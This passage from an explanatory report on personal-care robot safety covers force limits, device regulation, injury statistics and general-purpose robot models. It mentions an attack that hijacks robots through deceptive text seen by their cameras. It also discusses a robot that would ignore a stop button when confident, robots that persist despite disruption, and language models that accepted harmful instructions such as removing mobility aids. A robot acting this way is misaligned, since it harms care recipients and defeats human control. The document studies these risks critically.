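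A fork makes the problem much worse. According to Zanella and colleagues, the tabulated forces typically assume a contact area of no more than 1 square centimetre. If 65 newtons is acceptable over that area, the same pressure under fork tips covering 2 square millimetres corresponds to a force of only 1.3 newtons, close to the 1-newton threshold on the Washington arm. The permitted speed would also fall by a factor of 50, to about 2 mm per second. That is too slow for eating, so a feeding robot needs a softer utensil and a fast response to contact. Under ISO/TS 15066, engineers should also avoid contact with the face and eyes wherever practicable, so 65 newtons was not meant as a target for feeding.

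For most body parts, the specification allows at least twice as much force in the first half-second as in sustained contact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), for example, applies limits of 280 newtons for the first half-second and 140 for sustained contact. Measurement matters because the formula allowed a speed of only 0.13 metres per second in the paper's clamping test, but a robot with a soft, touch-sensitive skin wired to the emergency stop could move at 0.45 and stay within the force limits.

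*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 standard requires installers to measure the force and pressure of contact, which the 2011 edition didn't require. Zanella and colleagues add that only a particular application, not the robot itself, can now count as collaborative. This rule is useful for personal care because an arm that is safe with a sponge may be dangerous with a razor.

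The evidence behind the limits is still changing. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) describe most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary and offer new ones from tests on 112 people. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested 40 healthy men. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* compares a trial of 37 people with earlier studies and finds that results vary considerably with the kind of contact.

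Testing more volunteers like these wouldn't settle what is safe for a care recipient. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the factory limits are meant to keep collisions tolerable for workers. Depending on the risk, the limit may be the onset of pain or of a minor injury such as a small bruise. A worker might have such a collision a few times a year, but a washing robot presses on someone every day. Fragile skin may also tear before it hurts, and a person with a spinal cord injury may feel no pain at all. A care robot should therefore stay far below the factory limits.

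### Medical devices and cosmetic machines

Whether a robot is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. US law covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, provided they don't work mainly through chemical action. The European Union's medical device regulation also covers products intended to compensate for a disability. An arm sold to shave people with paralysis would therefore normally be a medical device in Europe, but the same arm sold to barbers would not.

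Medical device status may bring less scrutiny than buyers expect. American rules put eating, dressing and grooming aids for patients in the lowest-risk class and generally exempt them from review before sale. A robot that works in a fundamentally different way from existing aids can lose this exemption, so developers of autonomous arms should ask the FDA early whether it applies. In Europe, makers of most of the lowest-risk devices declare their own compliance with the rules. A feeding robot can therefore be accurately described as a "registered medical device" even if no regulator has examined its trial results.

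Even these light rules don't cover many cosmetic machines. The European regulation applies to some products without a medical purpose, including skin fillers, liposuction equipment and hair-removal lasers, but not to machines that cut hair, paint nails or attach eyelashes. In the United States, a hair-transplant robot needs clearance because it cuts living tissue for a surgical purpose. A machine that glues extensions to lashes probably doesn't need clearance, although it works a few millimetres from the eye. General product-safety and machinery laws still apply to it. Its distance from the eye would be a better guide to how much testing it needs than whether its purpose is medical.

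### What a record without injuries proves

A developer who has seen no injuries may be tempted to report a rate of zero. But if the true chance of injury per trial is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

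Taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 3 in the estimate for hair-transplant patients comes from this formula.

Suppose nobody was hurt in a study the size of Hao and colleagues' dressing trials, with 264 dressings of 12 people. If the dressings were independent, the upper bound would be 1.1%. They aren't, because a person whose shoulder is easily hurt brings the same shoulder to all 22 of her dressings. If each participant counts only once, the exact formula gives 22%. The truth is usually somewhere in between, and statisticians estimate it with a correction:

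effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per person − 1) × similarity)

Similarity runs from 0, when one person's trials are no more alike than anyone else's, to 1, when they all turn out the same.

| Similarity | Effective trials | Upper bound on injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 264 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 85 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

Even a little similarity triples the bound, so ten more participants would be worth far more than ten more dressings each.

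Feeding robots need much larger tests. Someone who eats 90 bites a day receives 32,850 a year. To show that a robot would injure her less than once a year, its developers would need about 98,500 transfers without an injury, or about 156,000 if one injury occurred. FEAST's home trial had 76 transfers. Even if none caused an injury, that would rule out only injury rates above 3.9% per transfer, which is three or four injuries a day for this person. The real rate is surely far lower, but the reasons to think so come from the robot's design, because the trial was much too small to show it.

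One diner would need three years to complete 98,500 transfers, while 100 diners could complete them in 11 days. The larger group would provide better evidence about differences between people, but the test would be too short to reveal a joint that wears out after a year. A robot approaching a mannequin's face every ten seconds could also finish in less than 12 days. That is a good way to find worn parts and software crashes, but it would not show what happens when someone sneezes.

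Developers can reduce the number of tests needed by testing each safeguard separately. Suppose the camera dangerously misjudges the position of an eye in fewer than one approach in 1,000, and a physical guard fails in fewer than one such case in 1,000. Injuries would then occur in fewer than one approach in a million, or less than about once in 30 years for this diner. Each safeguard's failure rate takes only about 3,000 tests to support. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are unrelated. If a spasm both throws off the camera's estimate and pushes the guard aside, the combined risk could be close to one in 1,000.

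Failures that require someone to help are common enough to measure directly. If a user finishes 60 meals in a row without help, the upper bound on the rate of these failures is about one meal in 20. This run takes 20 days at three meals a day and is a reasonable minimum before the supervisor leaves the room.

### Evidence to ask for before unsupervised use

A care recipient, or whoever is choosing for her, should ask the supplier for the items below. If one is missing, she may still be able to use the robot with someone beside her.

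- The hazard list, with the names of the care recipients and clinicians who helped to write it.
- Peak force and pressure, measured with the actual tool at the fastest setting and with the body part unable to recoil.
- A record of what the robot did when testers cut the power, the network and each sensor in turn, halfway through a task.
- Results from people with similar movement, sensation, speech and skin to hers, and the reasons anyone dropped out.
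- Failure rates while the user was talking, tired or distracted.
- Every intervention during home trials, including the small ones.
- The number of people and contacts behind any claim of "no injuries", with the upper bound, and a list of near misses.
- The edition of each standard used, who did the testing, and whether the robot is a medical device.
- A supervised trial in her own home, in the chair or bed she will use, at her worst time of day.
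- A rehearsal in which she calls for help without warning and somebody times how long it takes to arrive.

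## Applying these lessons to general-purpose robots

The engineers of a feeding arm know what it will hold, where it will touch people and roughly how each movement should go. Companies build general-purpose robots to follow ordinary instructions, including ones for tasks the company never tested. For example, an owner who has her robot fold towels can also tell it to wash her face with one.

### How a general-purpose robot works

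Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, is a typical system for general-purpose robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how it divides the work between two kinds of model. A reasoning model interprets the instruction, plans the steps and tracks progress. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a description of each step into motor commands. When someone told a humanoid using the system to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf, it walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin.

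The controller learned these movements from examples, so engineers can't check them as they would check a feeding arm's program. In the Washington arm, software written by people lowers the force limit before the fork approaches the mouth. A learned controller may have no identifiable step that does this. Engineers can set limits on it, but they mostly have to test it to learn what it does.

A robot that does one task well may do a similar-looking task poorly. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces DeepMind's own results, in which a robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. A humanoid picked things up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. Similarly, a robot that can take off someone's sock might not be able to put it back on.

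The software can also change after the sale. On its *Gemini Robotics ER* page, Google told developers to replace an older reasoning model by August 31, 2026, a month after its successor came out. The new model did much better on safety tests, so the change was probably an improvement. But a care robot built on the old model would have been running a different one within a month, and its earlier trial results would no longer have applied.

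A robot that obeys speech in a home needs to know whose instructions count, because it may also hear relatives, visitors, children and a television. Written words can mislead it too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an attack that takes over robots by placing deceptive text where their cameras will see it.

### What home robots do near people's bodies

Home humanoids are on sale, but they mostly do housework. 1X's NEO costs about $20,000 and has hands that can sense touch and limit their force. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it. Vargas argues in *Home robots can already walk* (2026) that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can manage everyday chores.

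A company in Wuhan planned to lend 100 humanoids to households from the third quarter of 2026. According to China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), its promotional video shows the robot cooking, cleaning the toilet and folding laundry, but not touching anyone. Most humanoids go to places other than homes. HumanoidMegaHub, citing Counterpoint Research, puts worldwide shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with most of the growth in theme parks, shops and other public venues.

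Makers' documents give little support for using these robots for personal care. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) limit NEO to "personal, domestic use", but this is a ban on resale. The terms neither allow nor forbid using NEO to wash or feed someone. Separate terms of sale govern the purchase, so a buyer should check those and ask 1X.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for its reasoning model, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Bringing a fork to a person's mouth fits that description, even if the seller calls it housework. Google also requires developers to get consent from people near the robot if it collects their images or voices, but that consent covers only the use of data, not touch.

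### Permission for a specific contact

With a feeding arm, a care recipient can agree to have a fork brought to her lips and refuse to have her mouth wiped. If she tells a general-purpose robot "Help me get ready for bed," her request is much harder to turn into a list of permitted touches, because it could mean fetching a nightdress, pulling it over her head or washing her first.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have worked on when a robot should ask about an unclear instruction. In 2023 Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google published KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. The model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. Beforehand, the developers test the model on instructions for which they know the right step, and choose a cutoff that the right step passes in, say, 95% of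 cases. The robot acts if exactly one step passes the cutoff, and otherwise asks a person.

Suppose a woman spills soup on the table and on her chin, and says, "Wipe that up." The model gives the table a probability of 0.55, her chin 0.35 and the floor 0.10. The table and her chin are both above the cutoff of 0.2, so the robot asks which she means.

KnowNo's guarantee holds only on average, and only if the instructions at home resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. If one instruction in 20 involves touching someone, a robot could misinterpret every one of those and still be right 95% of the time. Developers could set a separate, stricter cutoff for touch, but the robot would still be estimating what the person meant. If the person has never agreed to have their face wiped, the robot should ask first, even when the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "wipe the chin" as the intended meaning.

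AI systems can also be bad at recognising when to ask. Trinh, Luu and colleagues tested AI agents that write software. The agents solved 80% to 90% of problems within three attempts when they had all the information, but only about 30% when they had to ask a person for some of it. Writing software is very different from washing someone, but a robot also has to notice a gap in its instructions before it can ask about it.

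Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a stricter kind of permission, which covers one robot doing one class of task at one site. Robots that physically assist people would need live supervision, and would be allowed even less autonomy for more intimate or clinical contact. A good record in a care home wouldn't count towards permission to work in a private house. Robots that keep learning would have a lower cap on their autonomy, because they may behave differently after a month of use.

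The proposal is a sensible answer to the problem of updates, but it comes from a company promoting its own certification scheme, and Eide and Holt acknowledge that no trials support its thresholds. Under one threshold, a care-home robot that doesn't physically assist anyone could work with less supervision after 400 hours with at most one intervention. But one intervention in 400 hours is statistically compatible with a true rate almost five times the permitted one.

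The site's operator and a named responsible person would grant the permission, which leaves out the person whose body the robot touches. She needs her own list of permitted contacts, with "no" as the default for everything else, and neither the model nor a visitor should be able to change it. After a major update, someone should show her how the robot now behaves and ask her again. With those additions, permission for a specific contact carries over well to general-purpose robots. But the list is still difficult to enforce because the robot has to know whose body it is about to touch, and which part. The general-purpose model in He and colleagues' simulation got this wrong every time it made contact.

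### A stop that always works

A feeding arm can halt and hold its position, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall over. ABC News notes that a humanoid that trips could injure someone with limited mobility. A two-legged robot therefore has to reach a stable posture before it stops, which takes time and working software. A wheeled base avoids most of this problem and is the better choice for a robot that leans over a bed.

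Persistence may also be a selling point for a household robot. An executive of the Wuhan company told China Daily that its robot keeps working until it finishes, even when somebody deliberately disrupts it. This is useful if a child moves the laundry basket, but during personal care the robot could also treat a woman pushing away a washcloth as a disruption and continue washing her.

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2016, is a mathematical model of when a robot has reason to let a person stop it. The robot's goal is to do what the person values, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If she always decides correctly, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, because she will allow the action when it helps her and stop it when it doesn't.

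Suppose a robot is about to wash a woman's back, and the wash is worth 1 if she wants it and −2 if she doesn't. The conclusion depends on how reliable her signals are and how uncertain the robot is. The last column assumes that a fifth of her signals are wrong, perhaps because a spasm makes her hit the stop button or she can't reach it in time.

| Robot's estimate that she wants the wash | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting if she makes no errors | Value of waiting if 20% of her signals are wrong |
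|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

At 70%, the robot should wait for her decision even though some of her signals are wrong. At 95%, going ahead scores higher than letting her decide, so a robot that followed this calculation would ignore her stop button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this weakness. It is especially serious in personal care, because the robot would override people with spasms, unclear speech or dementia more readily than anyone else. The calculation would be more dangerous if the robot were wrongly confident.

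A stop should therefore never depend on the robot's estimate of whether the person means it. It needs its own circuit or a simple separate program, like the Washington arm's watchdog, that can override the learned model. This separation matters even more in general-purpose robots, since nobody can inspect a learned controller for a tendency to keep going after it is told to stop.

The large model can't be the robot's only means of stopping. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that DeepMind's reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. But according to Utomo, its real-time version accepts only one picture per second, so a fork moving at 14 cm per second would travel 14 cm between pictures. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes an earlier version's ability to stop near people as "not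 a guaranteed safety-rated system". Resuming automatically would also ignore a person's refusal of care.

### Asking more when harm is irreversible

The rule for haircuts was to ask when the expected harm outweighs the burden of a question. The designer of a haircutting robot can estimate the harm of each cut beforehand, but a general-purpose robot would have to estimate the harm itself for tasks its designer never considered.

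Models are only moderately good at judging physical risk. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on written scenarios based on real hospital injury reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. In 74% of cases, the best models correctly judged whether a proposed action would reduce, increase or not affect the risk. In 66%, they correctly judged how severe the likely injury would be after the action. Newer models probably do better, but a robot that misjudges severity will ask about the wrong things.

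Another approach from alignment research is to penalise a robot in training for closing off possibilities. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind developed one version in 2018. In simplified form:

score = task reward − weight × loss of reachable situations

A robot that breaks a vase can never return to a situation where the vase is intact, so the method deducts points even if nobody thought to forbid breaking vases. This makes the method attractive for open-ended tasks.

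The penalty is known to fail when it compares the world with its starting state, because the robot then gains by preventing other people from making lasting changes. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated agent that takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. A feeding robot trained this way would have a reason to keep food from the person it is supposed to feed. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing removes that reason, but can lead the robot to rescue something and then undo the rescue.

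The penalty also doesn't depend on what the person wants. A fringe cut to exactly the length she requested is as irreversible as one cut much too short. A painful comb stroke may leave no lasting change, so the robot would receive almost no penalty for it. KnowNo does account for what she wants, but it counts choosing the wrong cup and making a wrong cut as equal errors.

Until models estimate harm better, a fixed list of actions that always require asking for consent again would be safer. It could include using scissors on hair, giving medicine and putting anything in someone's mouth, and the robot's supplier should disable any of these that nobody has tested. The list will miss some dangers, so the model's own estimate could add questions but shouldn't remove any. The practice carries over in this cruder form, provided that a physical barrier still protects against mistakes that asking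 can't prevent.

### Letting the user recover from errors

The man who used the Washington arm at home kept many meals from failing by steering it himself. He could hardly steer a humanoid the same way, since a single hand on DeepMind's test robot has 22 joints.

Speech could make up for some of this. Saying "No, the other sleeve" is easier than steering two arms, and a general-purpose robot is more likely to understand it. But speech can fail, so she needs a backup way to correct the robot as well as to stop it.

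DeepMind wants its robots to notice and correct their own mistakes. Its reasoning model watches video of a task and estimates which fifth of the task the robot has reached. It is right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and DeepMind reports that this beats competing models. A robot using it could decide that a sleeve is on when it has only reached the elbow. An estimate that is off by one fifth would often be harmless, so the figure may make the model look worse than it is. The wearer still needs a way to say that the robot hasn't finished.

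A remote operator is another way to recover. DeepMind's reasoning model did better when it directed a person controlling a robot (74.0%) than when it directed a robot's own action model (60.0%). Human operators can presumably make sense of a vague instruction and recover from a bad grip. But an operator may see the owner undressed, which the owner may not have agreed to when she agreed to be washed. At a minimum, the robot should ask before connecting anyone, show who is in control and keep a log of connections, as one of EVE's users wanted.

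Of the four practices, user recovery carries over least well to general-purpose robots. A person can still cancel a task or correct the robot in words, but if it gets her arm stuck in a sleeve and doesn't understand her instructions, she will need someone else to free her.

### What language models accept

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; final version 2025, with Hundt as first author), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested whether several highly rated language models would reject harmful instructions for robots. The models accepted some dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions, including sexual predation and taking away people's mobility aids. The researchers also found discrimination in the models' responses.

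Moving a mobility aid can harm its owner even when the movement is gentle. A robot that rolls a wheelchair into the next room, perhaps while tidying up, doesn't exceed any force limit, but it may leave the owner unable to get out of bed. The robot needs to know whose wheelchair it is and whether she agreed to have it moved, and it can't determine either from the movement alone.

These models are old and answered in text, so the results are weak evidence about a robot on sale in late 2026, but better evidence that developers need to test for this kind of harm. Other early tests gave similar results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that in SafeAgentBench, which sets hazardous household tasks in a simulator, the most cautious agent running on GPT-4 rejected only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. The same review covers attacks on the much newer GPT-6-series models, which refused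 none of them. Human judges counted 72% to 94% of these attacks as successful.

Refusing bad instructions isn't enough either. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that many household dangers arise during harmless tasks, and that simply halting leaves the task undone. "Run me a bath" is a harmless instruction, but the water may be scalding. The robot should add cold water and check the temperature again before the bather gets in.

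### DeepMind's safety tests

DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test "semantic safety", the common sense to foresee that an action could hurt someone. Jindal and colleagues introduced the second version in September 2025. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 images in which a model has to respect a particular robot's limits, such as how much it can lift.

The best models identified the likely type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios. With video, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40 for GPT-5. In the image test, models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had particular trouble judging what a given gripper could hold.

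By July 2026, the scores on DeepMind's newer tests were much higher, as Utomo reports:

| Model | Followed safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (older model) | 47.2% | 51.1% |

The improvement between the two Gemini models is impressive. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented a newer action model as improving dexterity, reliability and safety. Still, 93.0% means seven errors in 100, and the proximity test is a poor measure of personal care, because a robot that washes someone is always within a metre of her. The test measures whether a model detects people in time for the robot to stop before it reaches them, as in a factory. A care robot also has to determine where it may touch the person and whether she still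 agrees.

Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes a newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that comes closer to this. It tests whether a model refuses tasks that break the robot's limits, triggers a protective stop, keeps the robot from attempting tasks it probably can't do, and asks a person when an instruction or scene is unclear. These abilities would all help in personal care, but a personal care benchmark should also include cases where a person agrees and then changes her mind.

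### Judging a danger and acting safely

A model that correctly judges a described scene has identified the danger in an account someone else prepared. A robot has to notice the danger without such an account, and it can fail to do so, to change its plan in response, to carry out the new plan accurately or to do all this in time.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an agent whose written reasoning discussed obstacles that its plans ignored. It also mentions researchers who let a leading model steer a real robot directly and stopped the tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in AGENTSAFE, a 2025 benchmark, where even models that perceived scenes well rejected almost no hazardous instructions. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that telling an AI model its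 target was a real person didn't make it attack less, although the model often judged such an attack harmful when asked separately.

In IS-Bench, which has 161 simulated household scenarios, prompting models to think about safety made agents safer, but they completed fewer tasks. Developers therefore need to report both safety and task completion. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes DeepMind's layered approach, in which a higher layer reasons about safety and separate systems below it prevent collisions. This is the right structure for personal care too, as long as the lower layer can distinguish permitted contact from a collision.

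### What doesn't carry over

A fixed force limit works when a robot always holds the same tool. The Washington arm's 1-newton limit near the face suits a fork, but a robot with that limit couldn't scrub a back, and a limit high enough for scrubbing would be dangerous with a fork. A general-purpose robot may do both tasks in one morning. It could choose the limit by recognising the tool, but if it misidentified the tool, it could set the wrong limit. Electronic tags on the tools would set the limit more reliably, and the robot could refuse to touch anyone with an untagged object.

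Testing also depends on knowing the task. The 3 ÷ *n* bound on injuries applies to each task separately, so 3,000 arm washes without injury provide almost no evidence that shaving is safe. A supplier can't run thousands of trials of every task an owner might request. It can test a few kinds of contact thoroughly and block the rest, but the robot can then do fewer of the tasks that involve touching people.

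The home users in the best feeding trials were co-authors who understood their robots and wanted them to work. An ordinary buyer may not know why the arm has stopped, and other people in the house may not act in her interest. A tired relative could order the robot to wash her while she resists, or to put her wheelchair out of reach. Feeding studies provide almost no evidence on such misuse because everyone in them was trying to help.

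Those trials also had a researcher in the room to restart the software or tighten a fork. A remote operator can do some of this, but can't lift a fallen robot off someone's legs.

### The case for broader models

General-purpose models might nevertheless be better than narrow systems at recognising discomfort. A narrow system detects only the cues that its designers chose. WAFFLE's sensors could detect chewing and speech, but not that a diner had just received bad news. A broader model could combine a person's face, words and situation, and might infer from "that's my bad shoulder" that it should start with the other sleeve.

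The July 2026 scores give this view some support. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which weren't built for robots, did much better on the two safety tests than DeepMind's older robotics model. Jindal and colleagues also found that models broke fewer physical limits when they had more time to reason. Narrow systems also make mistakes that a broader model might avoid, such as the Washington arm's face detection errors at home.

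But none of these tests measured discomfort. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have won because they were newer or larger, and the highest scores went to a model that combined broad training with specialised training for robots. Models have also done worse with video than with text, and a robot has to recognise a wince by sight. Smaller models that can run quickly on a robot generally scored lower still. Care recipients may also be harder to read than most people in the training data, since spasticity, for example, can cause a grimace without pain.

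Researchers could test the claim by filming care recipients during robot-assisted meals and washes and asking them afterwards to mark each moment when they felt uncomfortable. They could then compare how many of those moments a narrow system and a broad model detect in time to respond. They should include people whose faces and voices are hard to read, and report false alarms as well as misses.

For now, a robot can use a broad model's judgement only to act more cautiously. If the model detects discomfort, the robot can slow down, pause if that is safe, or check with the person. Even if the model classifies the person as happy, the robot must not touch any part of the body they haven't agreed to have touched, and it must stop when they tell it to.
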